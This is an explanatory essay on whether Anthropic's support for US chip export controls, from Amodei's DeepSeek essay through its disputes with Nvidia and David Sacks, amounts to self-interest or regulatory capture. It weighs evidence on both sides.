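# Is Anthropic's case for chip export controls self-interested? The dispute over Dario Amodei's "On DeepSeek and Export Controls"

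## What did Amodei's essay argue, and what is regulatory capture?

Chip export controls are US rules that ban the sale of advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China and some other countries, or require a license for it. In late January 2025, Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had made those rules more important. Amodei is chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models and competes with DeepSeek. Critics immediately disputed the essay, and some have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which is when a regulator comes to serve the industry or firm it regulates instead of the public.

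### The controls, DeepSeek and the first op-ed

Most of the chips in question are graphics processing units (GPUs), which supply the enormous computing power, or "compute", that AI models need. The US government restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Nvidia, the leading US designer of AI chips, then made slower versions for China that fell below the legal thresholds. A year later the Commerce Department changed the thresholds to cover some of them, and in December 2024 it added high-speed memory chips to the controls. The AI Diffusion Rule of 15 January 2025 exempted 18 partner countries from licensing, capped the computing power that most others could buy, and set a presumption that licences for China, Russia and North Korea would be refused.

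The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. In August 2025 it approved sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China on terms that gave the government 15% of the proceeds. It tightened the restrictions again in November 2026, the week of Trump's planned visit to China, according to the Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

DeepSeek released a language model called V3 in December 2024 and followed it in January with R1, which reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Claude is a closed model, which customers can use only through Anthropic or a licensed partner. DeepSeek said training V3 cost about $5.5 million, a figure the blogger thezvi, in *DeepSeek v3*, thought fair if it counts only computing. DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million input tokens (fragments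 of words) and $0.28 per million output tokens, compared with $3 and $15 for Claude Sonnet. Services sold access to R1 at about a thirtieth of the price of o1, OpenAI's comparable model, according to *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%.

Amodei had taken his position on chips before R1 came out. On 6 January, he and Matt Pottinger, who had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, published the opinion piece *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* in the Wall Street Journal (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025). They urged the incoming administration to strengthen the controls. They wrote that Chinese firms were using shell companies to set up data centres in countries that could still import US chips. They wanted such countries to receive chips only if the data centres met verifiable security standards and promised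 not to help China's AI efforts, and they wanted the government to track the hardware.

Some sceptics expected buyers to switch to Chinese chips. Amodei and Pottinger replied that Huawei's Ascend chips were substantially weaker than Nvidia's best and that no noteworthy cluster of them existed outside China. They also cited the head of ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, who had said the equipment controls would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West in high-end manufacturing.

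### The essay's argument

The essay begins with scaling laws, which Amodei had helped to document at OpenAI. Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, points out that Amodei led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 there. According to the scaling laws, a model's results on a wide range of cognitive tasks improve smoothly as developers put more compute into training. In Amodei's illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.

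Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same result for less money. If a new technique doubles efficiency, the model that solves 40% of the tasks costs $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei argues that such savings lead companies to spend more on training, not less, because a smarter model is so valuable that they put all the savings into building a better one, limited only by their funds. Much of his case depends on this claim. If he is right, efficiency gains make each chip more useful to its owner, and DeepSeek's ingenuity is a reason to withhold chips from China.

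Amodei then explains R1 by pointing to a stage of training that developers had only begun to scale up in 2024. After a model has learned from internet text, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to teach it to reason step by step. Spending on this stage was still so low that raising it from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, so for a short while any company with a strong base model could build a good reasoning model cheaply. He expected this period to end as companies moved to spending hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars on the stage. He was more impressed by V3 because of its engineering.

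He denied, however, that V3 had changed the economics of AI, and he supported the denial with some arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, nine to twelve months earlier. Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of quality falls about fourfold a year, so a developer in late 2024 should have been able to match the year-old US models for roughly a quarter of the money. V3 did not match them, in his view. He put it about a factor of two behind on the scaling curve, which halves the expected cost again:

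4 (a year of falling costs) × 2 (lower quality) = 8

A training cost one-eighth that of the US models would thus have been normal. If Sonnet cost $30 million, an eighth would be $3.75 million. DeepSeek's reported cost, which Amodei rounds to $6 million, would be only a fivefold saving. He called the company "on-trend at best". He considered it new and geopolitically significant that a Chinese firm was the first to show the expected saving.

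Outsiders can check only part of this. Amodei declined to give Sonnet's exact cost, and the factor of two is his own estimate of a competitor's product, though he considered it generous to DeepSeek. The fourfold rate is also a guess. His team's published estimate, from 2020, was 1.68 times a year. At that rate, the normal saving would be about 3.4 times, and a fivefold saving would exceed the trend. He chose a higher rate because progress had probably sped up and the older figure left out hardware, among other things.

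The $6 million also paid for a single training run. DeepSeek as a company reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's "Hopper" chips, worth about $1 billion, and Amodei guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major US AI companies owned. The reported stock included three models, the H100, H800 and H20. US rules had banned sales of the H100 to China since its release, so any that DeepSeek held must have been smuggled, although Nvidia had stated that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls. The H800 was legal until October 2023, and DeepSeek's had probably shipped before then. The H20, which was less efficient for training models but more efficient for running them, was still legal in January 2025, and Amodei thought the government should ban it.

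Amodei wrote that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and that such AI would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He was certain that several US companies would have the chips. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", but he did not expect the balance to last, because China could direct more of its talent, capital and focus to military uses and might take a commanding lead. If China could not get them, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, and only the US and its allies would have the most powerful models. Their lead might last, because AI systems can help to build better ones. He thought only well-enforced export controls could keep millions of chips out of China.

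Amodei believed the controls were not designed to stop a few tens of thousands of chips, so he did not take DeepSeek's stock as evidence that they had failed. He argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion, and that a million chips may be hard to move physically. (At the price of $20,000 a chip implied by DeepSeek's stock, a million would cost $20 billion.) He also saw DeepSeek's mix of chip models as a sign that the controls were working, since without them the company would probably have owned only H100s.

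This is slightly at odds with the op-ed from three weeks earlier. In it, Amodei and Pottinger cited the head of a leading Chinese AI firm, who called the chip embargo his main obstacle, as proof that the controls worked. In the essay, Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was not substantially shorter on resources than its US competitors. Both statements can be true if the controls constrain firms only at larger scale, and Amodei predicted in a footnote that the gap would grow greatly with the next generation of chips. But that makes the case for the controls in January 2025 largely a forecast.

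### What Amodei wrote about interests

Amodei began by setting aside whether DeepSeek threatened "US AI companies like Anthropic", though he added that he found many such claims greatly overstated. He did not discuss what Anthropic might gain from the controls, but he wrote that they were "not a way to duck the competition" with China, because companies in democracies would still have to build better models. He saw DeepSeek's staff as smart, curious researchers, not adversaries, and objected to the authoritarian government they answer to. In a footnote, he added that China should share in the benefits of AI for science, medicine and quality of life, and that the aim was to deny it military dominance.

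The essay also contains a good deal of praise for Claude. Amodei called Sonnet much better than V3 at real-world coding and wrote that on coding, style of conversation and some other tasks "there's just no comparison with DeepSeek". Some of this praise supports his argument, since the factor of two depends on V3 being the weaker model. The remark about conversational style does not, and he conceded that such qualities don't show up in the scaling numbers. He also left out DeepSeek's price for V3, which was roughly a twentieth of Sonnet's for input and a fiftieth for output. A reader who already suspected a sales motive would have found support for that suspicion in the essay, though none of this makes the security argument wrong.

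### Regulatory capture

The best-known statement of the idea that firms turn regulation to their own ends is *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He expected every industry with enough political power to try to keep new competitors out.

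One of Stigler's examples resembles the present dispute. Quotas on imported oil cost Americans $5 billion or more a year in higher prices, and the public-interest justification was that the country needed a domestic supply in case of war. Stigler thought that even oilmen would laugh at this. He argued that if defence had been the goal, a tariff would have been cheaper, because the treasury would have kept the profits that the quotas gave the industry. His reasoning suggests asking whether the form of chip controls suits the security aim or the commercial one. The parallel is loose, because oil quotas kept foreign oil out of the American market, whereas chip controls withhold an input from Chinese developers and leave American customers free to use Chinese models.

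Later scholars found Stigler's standard of proof too easy. He proposed to work out the purpose of a law from who gains by it, but every regulation moves money around, so a search for winners nearly always finds some. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore define capture more strictly: an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should do three things:

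- set out an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry meant to bring this about and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

They call the fact that an industry benefits from a rule "deeply insufficient" to prove regulatory capture, and say a motive is not enough either. They admit that such a high standard will miss some real cases.

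Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the rule or replaced it entirely. Under weak capture, special interests have reduced the rule's benefits, but it still does more good than having no rule. An industry can capture policy by weakening rules as well as by obtaining them, and Carpenter and Moss call the weakening corrosive capture. Chip controls most directly regulate sellers such as Nvidia, while Anthropic is a user of chips. The definition can include interests outside the regulated industry, so it can cover an AI company that presses for tighter controls, but it covers a chip seller that presses for looser ones at least as easily.

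For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about AI policy in early 2024. Most did not think companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence the companies had. The majority feared that rules would be too weak or that there would be none. Only three raised the use of policy to affect competition, and one of those thought regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run costs billions of dollars. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, since companies make them when it suits their interests. They also found that companies cited an "AI arms race" with China to argue against regulation. The interviews took place before DeepSeek's rise and dealt with rules for AI systems, so they are only indirectly relevant to chip export controls.

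The charge against Amodei can mean that Anthropic benefits from chip controls, that it asks for them because it benefits, that it has captured the officials who write them, or that the controls are bad policy. Market evidence can settle whether Anthropic benefits. Its motive is harder to establish and would take internal documents or a record of positions that shift with the company's commercial interests. Proving capture requires everything on Carpenter and Moss's list. Whether the controls are bad policy depends on how they affect China's military power, chipmakers' revenue and everyone else who needs chips.

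None of these claims proves the next. A company can profit from a rule it never sought. A seat-belt maker may lobby for a seat-belt law purely for the money, but that doesn't make the law bad. Officials can write a bad rule through honest error. Even proof of capture wouldn't settle whether a rule is worth having, since a weakly captured rule may still be better than none.

Amodei's motive matters where readers have to take his word, as they do for Sonnet's training cost and, to some extent, for how far V3 fell short. It matters much less for claims that anyone can investigate, such as whether smugglers could hide $10 billion of chips or how soon Huawei could match Nvidia.

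## Who made the self-interest charge, and how did Anthropic reply?

Only some of the accusations against Anthropic concern chips. The earliest critics responded directly to Amodei's essay, and in May 2025 Nvidia attacked Anthropic's support for the AI Diffusion Rule. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, first complained about state AI laws in October 2025 and raised chips five months later. In July 2026 the argument shifted to open-weight models.

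### Early answers to the essay

Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts open models for anyone to download. In his post *Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face on Dario's "On DeepSeek and Export Controls"*, read aloud on a podcast on 31 January 2025, he called Amodei's essay "quite painful to read", though he admired Anthropic and used Claude for coding.

Wolf thought the first half of the essay read like a long attempt to show that closed models were still well ahead, and he didn't trust the evidence. Amodei relied mostly on tests that Anthropic had not published. He conceded that V3 came close to the best US models, then put it a factor of two behind. He also compared DeepSeek's published training cost with a vague figure for Claude. Wolf came away less convinced of Anthropic's lead.

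This criticism is largely fair. Amodei mentioned both external and internal tests but named none of them, so readers couldn't look them up. Wolf was less fair in suggesting that Amodei claimed closed-model companies had made all of DeepSeek's discoveries long before. Amodei left open how many of those discoveries US companies had already made, and he called DeepSeek's innovations "genuine and impressive".

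Wolf also objected that Amodei described a race between two countries when one of the competitors had given its model away. Wolf wrote that talk of an arms race might have made sense if both companies had kept their models closed. But any company in Europe, Africa or the US could download DeepSeek's model and run it without sending data to China. DeepSeek had also published a detailed technical report, and Hugging Face was already trying to reproduce what the report left out. Wolf added that open models make society more resilient, because many independent providers can run them and an outage at one company doesn't stop everything.

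Wolf accused Amodei of defending closed models, but not of wanting chip controls for the money. The Substack essay *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?* came closer to that charge. It pointed out that Anthropic had no reasoning model on sale, charged very high prices, and would soon have to explain how its next model compared with R1, and it argued that Amodei needed to lower people's opinion of R1 first. Anthropic did release a new model within a month of Amodei's essay, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at length before it answers. But the timing of his essay is weak evidence of a sales motive, because the uproar over R1 explains it just as well and an AI company nearly always has a new model on the way. The Substack essay also misread Amodei as denying that V3 could have cost only $6 million to train, a figure he had accepted.

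Another early reply, *Why we (don't) need export control* (2025), appeared on Hugging Face's site on 1 February. Its author rejected the choice between a unipolar and a bipolar world, since open models could let many countries and laboratories build on the same work. The author also worried that the controls would set a precedent, and that the US might restrict chips to Europe too if a European company one day threatened the American lead. The AI Diffusion Rule's caps already covered Poland and Greece, as Combs (2025) notes in *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip debate*.

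Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* carries a rebuttal by a Chinese AI engineer. The engineer agreed with Amodei that DeepSeek's result was a predictable next step and that export controls could delay Chinese companies, but denied that the controls could decide the outcome.

Amodei did not answer Wolf by name, but on 5 February Schneider (2025) asked him in *ChinaTalk* about DeepSeek's decision to release its weights. Amodei called the question mostly "a red herring" and said that nearly everything in the essay would have stood if DeepSeek had sold access to the model and kept the weights private. He cared more that a Chinese company could build a strong model and might scale it up to millions of chips. He doubted that a copy of the model on a flash drive would help a citizen of an autocracy resist a government with the biggest clusters.

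This is a good answer to Wolf's point about the race, because even if a company gives away every model it has released, its government can still use a larger stock of chips to train a stronger one in private. It doesn't address Wolf's complaint about evidence.

Schneider also raised Anthropic's commercial interest, telling Amodei that the company takes a margin on every call to its models. Amodei replied that someone has to run any model, open or closed, on a cloud, and that whoever does so takes a margin. He estimated that a model's strength accounts for 80% to 90% of how much it matters as a competitor. His estimate is partly an admission, because it implies that DeepSeek competes with Anthropic whether or not its weights are open.

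In the same interview he gave a reason for chip controls that he had left out of the essay. If the US were two years ahead, its companies could use perhaps six months of that lead to make their systems safe, but if the two countries were level, neither could slow down without falling behind.

### Nvidia and the smuggling stories

Nvidia's quarrel with Anthropic was about chips. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reached the Commerce Department in late April 2025, about two weeks before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect. Anthropic asked the government to keep the rule and tighten it. Buyers in countries whose chip imports the rule capped could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence, and Anthropic wanted a lower limit. It also wanted more money for enforcement. It suggested loosening the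 rule in one way, by allowing more chips to capped countries that signed agreements to prevent smuggling.

Anthropic summarised its submission the next day in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), which mentioned smugglers who hid processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed GPUs alongside live lobsters.

Nvidia, which stood to lose sales under the rule, told reporters that American firms should innovate rather than tell "tall tales" about the smuggling of "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*). It added that China had half of the world's AI researchers and that "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI" (TechRepublic, 2025, *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!*). Nvidia had a serious argument that controls won't secure an American win if Chinese companies have the talent to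 compete anyway. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, had also warned Congress that Huawei would take over the markets Nvidia had to leave.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "national security is bigger than the interest of any single company". The company stood by its submission and called shell companies and smuggling well-documented problems.

Both stories are true. Bloomberg's *Woman With Fake Baby Bump Caught Smuggling Computer Chips Into China* reports that on 25 November 2022, Chinese customs officers stopped a woman crossing from Macau with 202 processors and nine smartphones in a false belly. On 28 April 2023, Hong Kong Customs (2023) found 70 graphics cards and about 280 kilograms of live lobsters in the boot of a car that its driver had declared empty.

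But neither case involved AI chips, as Combs points out. The woman was carrying Intel processors for ordinary PCs. The graphics cards were a 2014 Nvidia model that sold for $160, according to PC Gamer's *Two men are facing jail time after trying to smuggle GPUs*. At that price, the whole load would be worth about $11,000. Tom's Hardware's *Smugglers Hid 70 Graphics Cards Among 617 Pounds of Live Lobster* treats the graphics card case as an attempt to avoid duty. Anthropic was wrong to offer these as examples of people getting round export controls. Nvidia was right that people don't smuggle AI servers strapped to their stomachs, since its Blackwell system is about the size of a car, but it wrongly implied that Anthropic had invented the stories.

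Anthropic also cited bigger cases, but one of those is doubtful too. It described a major operation that smuggled 53,000 banned chips, worth $12 million, through a South Korean company between 2020 and 2023. That is about $226 a chip, whereas an H100 costs roughly $23,500, judging by Anthropic's own figures. The shipments also began two years before the US restricted AI chips. These can hardly have been the kind of chips the AI Diffusion Rule covered. A case in Singapore is much more relevant. Anthropic said prosecutors there alleged a $390 million scheme to send servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek.

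Nvidia's Jensen Huang later told a Senate committee, on 3 December 2026, that "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the controls. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China. Anthropic was therefore right that smuggling was happening, though it chose poor examples. Huang's testimony doesn't show why Anthropic raised the problem.

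Nvidia won the immediate argument when the administration rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule that same May. Nvidia accused Anthropic again in August 2025, this time over open models. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" would stifle innovation and make AI less safe. Anthropic responded by repeating its statement in support of export controls, which did not address the complaint about open source.

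### Sacks on state laws, and then on chips

Responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Sacks wrote on X on 14 October 2025 that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He called Anthropic "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups, but did not mention chips.

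The concern behind the post is that a patchwork of state rules burdens small companies far more than large ones. Anthropic did take the other side on state laws. It opposed a proposal in Congress to block them for ten years, and it was the only major AI company to back SB 53, a California transparency law, according to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

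Amodei (2025) replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard and had backed SB 53 because Congress was too slow. He pointed out that the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

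The exemption is the best evidence in the statement, because a company that wanted to impose costs on small competitors would have little reason to propose it. The point about customers is weaker, because Anthropic would lose sales if it harmed start-ups that buy Claude but might gain from harming those that train competing models.

Amodei then brought up chips himself, in response to the argument by Sacks and others that state rules might give China the lead. He said that the real danger was "filling the PRC's data centers with US chips", and that Anthropic was giving up significant revenue by restricting sales to Chinese-controlled companies.

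Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and said it was trying to deploy AI thoughtfully and safely. He disclosed that Greylock had invested in the company. Sacks called him the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, and Elon Musk, who runs the competing company xAI, sided with Sacks. The exchange was about Anthropic's and Hoffman's character and had little to do with who gains from state AI laws.

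Sacks extended the charge to chips on 27 March 2026, in an episode of the podcast he co-hosts, All-In Podcast's *Anthropic's Generational Run, OpenAI Panics, AI Moats, Meta Loses Lawsuits* (2026). MRC Free Speech America, a conservative advocacy site, quotes him as saying that Anthropic wants "a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models", under which companies would need permission to release a new model or to sell GPUs anywhere in the world. He allowed that Anthropic might have ideological reasons and no wish to shut out competitors, but he still called the regime "a form of regulatory capture" because it helps big companies and creates barriers that new ones can't overcome.

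On chips, Sacks described Anthropic's position fairly accurately. In its 2025 submission, the company called a global licensing requirement "crucial", although the rule it defended exempted close allies and small orders. His conclusion is less secure, because Carpenter and Moss require intent for regulatory capture and Sacks set intent aside. That leaves only the claim that large companies benefit.

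He also grouped together two policies that affect competition differently. If developers needed a licence to release a model, a new American company would face a burden that Anthropic could bear more easily. Requiring a licence to export chips holds back developers abroad. It doesn't hinder the new American company, and might even leave more chips for it to buy at home.

### Open weights in July and August 2026

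In July 2026 a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, came close to the best US models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered acting against such models, including by sanctioning Chinese companies it accused of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Google and OpenAI, Anthropic's main closed-model competitors, held back at first and then signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic declined to sign, and Quartz (2026) reports that it came under pressure as a result.

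Sacks said on his podcast that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition", and ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) sets out his reasoning. American companies can download Chinese weights, run them on their own hardware and train them further, as Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor had done with an earlier Kimi model. If Washington labelled those weights as tainted by theft, American developers would hesitate to build on them, which in his view would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI. Sacks accepted that stealing weights is theft but thought distillation was different. He argued that AI companies defend their own right to learn from other people's published work, so they can't consistently object when someone learns from theirs.

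Amodei replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He conceded that banning American businesses from using them would protect US AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". He also thought such a ban would be useless for security. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, perhaps in secret and only for its army and state security ministry, and he thought American businesses' use of Chinese models had no effect on that danger.

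He asked for three other things:

- no sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and a crackdown on smuggling;
- action against distillation on an industrial scale, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow;
- mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei's reply is consistent with what he had told Schneider 17 months earlier, when he also said that open weights were fine up to a certain scale. It answers the accusation that Anthropic wanted a ban, but only partly answers Sacks, who had complained about penalties for distillation. Amodei supports such penalties without specifying them, and wants them aimed at the companies that do the distilling. It depends on how officials write the penalties whether they would also apply to an American business that had already built a product on the resulting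 weights.

The investor Gavin Baker said on the same podcast in August that several people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Sacks called this hubristic and repeated the charge of regulatory capture, according to Fortune (2026).

Amodei responded on 15 August with a long post on X, which Ma (2026) describes in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*. He wrote that Anthropic had supported policies that slow down the leading AI companies and give smaller ones an advantage. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate power but attributed this to scaling laws rather than regulation. He argued that open weights only shift power to whoever has the most chips. He wanted rules that would constrain companies like his own, and an oversight body modelled on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body.

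This defence works better for safety rules than for chip controls. If power goes to whoever has the most chips, export controls decide which countries gain power, and Anthropic is based in the country that keeps the chips.

Sacks was not persuaded about the tests either. In an episode that Shortform (2026) summarises, he predicted that bans on open models would come disguised as fairness, through safety standards that such models cannot meet by design. Amodei had lent this prediction some support by writing that developers can hardly monitor an open model's use and can never withdraw it. But he had also written that testing should decide whether open models are riskier, and that new training methods might make them safer. An open model could pass tests that measure what it can help someone do, but not tests that require the developer to be able to shut it off.

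## Who gains and who loses from chip export controls?

Anthropic makes no chips and does not offer Claude in China, so chip export controls cost it no direct sales. The controls could help Anthropic by weakening Chinese competitors, easing price pressure from cheap open-weight models, and leaving more chips for American buyers. These effects are plausible, but there is little evidence of how large they are.

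### What Anthropic could gain

The best US-designed chips are about four times as capable as China's best, and factories make perhaps a hundred times as many of them, according to *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, gave these figures to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025, citing testimony by Trump administration officials.

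The lead in models is much smaller. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Their Republican chairmen wrote that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in fields such as cybersecurity. They cited an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. An American developer had found it about as good at building complete cyberattacks as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

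Amodei attributes much of China's progress to distillation. In his July 2026 post on Anthropic's website, he wrote that distillation takes far less compute than training from scratch and can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones. The House committees also found that much of the apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models. This makes it hard to tell how much the controls help Anthropic. Without them, Chinese companies might have overtaken Anthropic, or they might be roughly where they are now. Chhabra asked the senators where the US would be without the controls, but did not offer an estimate.

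Even a short delay for its competitors would be worth money to Anthropic. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note for investors, puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks at six to twelve months. If the controls set a competitor back by half a year, Anthropic could charge a premium for much of a new model's useful life.

There is better evidence of competition from open-weight models. The committees found that American companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier, and that no American open-weight model matches them on price and performance. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). It also uses them to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model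 families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures are a poor measure of how much business the closed-model companies are losing.

Chip controls do little about this in the short run. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, where the controls don't apply. The controls can only weaken later models, by limiting the compute available to train them. They might even encourage Chinese companies to release more open-weight models, because a developer without enough chips to serve foreign customers has more reason to let them run the model themselves.

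Cheap models have not obviously hurt Anthropic so far. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz considers that growth disappointing, but he blames competition from OpenAI, customers' dislike of several Claude models and Anthropic's data-retention rules. Business customers were still paying premium prices that summer, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. PitchBook's explanation is that open-weight models can narrow the gap on benchmarks without replacing the tools companies have built around Claude.

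Anthropic does mention the threat in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before a planned public share sale. Zhou's *The China Clause* (2026) summarises the passages on China, in which Anthropic warns investors that distillation could help competitors launch cheaper products and that companies in less regulated countries might grow faster. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in such documents, so these warnings don't show how much business is at stake.

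In the filing, Anthropic says that US export restrictions have already affected the worldwide allocation of chips, and that further changes could affect the price and terms of compute. Making chips for China takes up factory capacity and high-speed memory that could be used to make chips for other buyers. While both are scarce, an export ban should leave more for American companies.

Lower compute prices could be Anthropic's largest gain from the controls. Mowshowitz puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. If the controls lowered the cost of that much compute by 1%, Anthropic would save about $8 billion. The 1% is an illustration, and Anthropic may already have fixed the price of much of what it has ordered. Its American competitors would also pay less, so the controls would give it no advantage over OpenAI.

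### What Anthropic has given up

Anthropic's clearest sacrifice came in September 2025. Its terms already barred customers in China, but Chinese companies could get access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any company more than 50% owned by companies based in China or another unsupported region, wherever it operates. Anthropic said that Chinese law could force these customers to share data or help the intelligence services. It also raised the commercial concern that these customers might distil its models and compete with American companies.

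An Anthropic executive put the cost of blocking AI sales to Chinese firms in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Five months later, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei put it at "several hundred million dollars" and offered it as proof that Anthropic had defended America's lead even when this went against its own short-term interest. Neither said over what period Anthropic would lose the money.

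By October 2025 Anthropic's annual run rate, which projects current sales over a full year, had gone from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, according to AllMind's summary of a statement by Amodei. If the lost revenue was between $200 million and $500 million a year, the cost was 3% to 7% of that run rate:

- $200 million ÷ $7 billion = 2.9%
- $500 million ÷ $7 billion = 7.1%

Anthropic's run rate was growing by about $670 million a month, so even the higher figure, $500 million, equaled about three weeks' growth. The decision would have looked more expensive in July 2025, when $500 million was an eighth of the $4 billion run rate reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in $500 million in less than three days.

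A sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would have refused to make it. The cut-off made distillation harder, which helps any developer of closed models, and it earned Anthropic credit in Washington. Chhabra cited it to the senators as an example of putting national security ahead of near-term profit, then asked Congress and the administration to consider similar restrictions for the whole industry. Such a rule would stop OpenAI and Google from picking up the customers Anthropic had turned away. It would also make sense on security grounds, since a ban by one company achieves little if its customers can switch to another.

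If a company that sincerely feared Chinese military AI had a 90% chance of cutting off these sales, and a purely commercial one had a 60% chance, the cut-off would multiply the odds of sincerity by only 1.5. These numbers are invented, and there is reason to think 60% is too high. Semafor called Anthropic the first US AI company to limit sales in this way, and Amodei said in October that it was still the only frontier developer to do so. If the cut-off had been good business, Anthropic's competitors would have had much the same reason to make it.

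Anthropic's support for chip controls is weaker evidence in its favour than the cut-off, because Nvidia and other chipmakers are the ones who lose sales. If a chipmaker asked for the same rules, that would be much stronger evidence. Amodei's refusal to back a ban on Chinese open-weight models is better evidence in his favour, since he conceded that a ban would protect companies like his.

Anthropic has also quarrelled with Nvidia, whose chips it uses, but this seems to have done Anthropic little harm. In November 2025, six months after their dispute over smuggling, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's hardware.

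The conflict with the White House has been more serious, but chips were only a small part of it. In December 2025 Semafor reported that the administration saw Anthropic as a drag on America's lead over China, in an article about the company's push for safety rules and its opposition to a freeze on state AI laws. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 because the company would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic would probably have had both disputes even if it had never mentioned chips.

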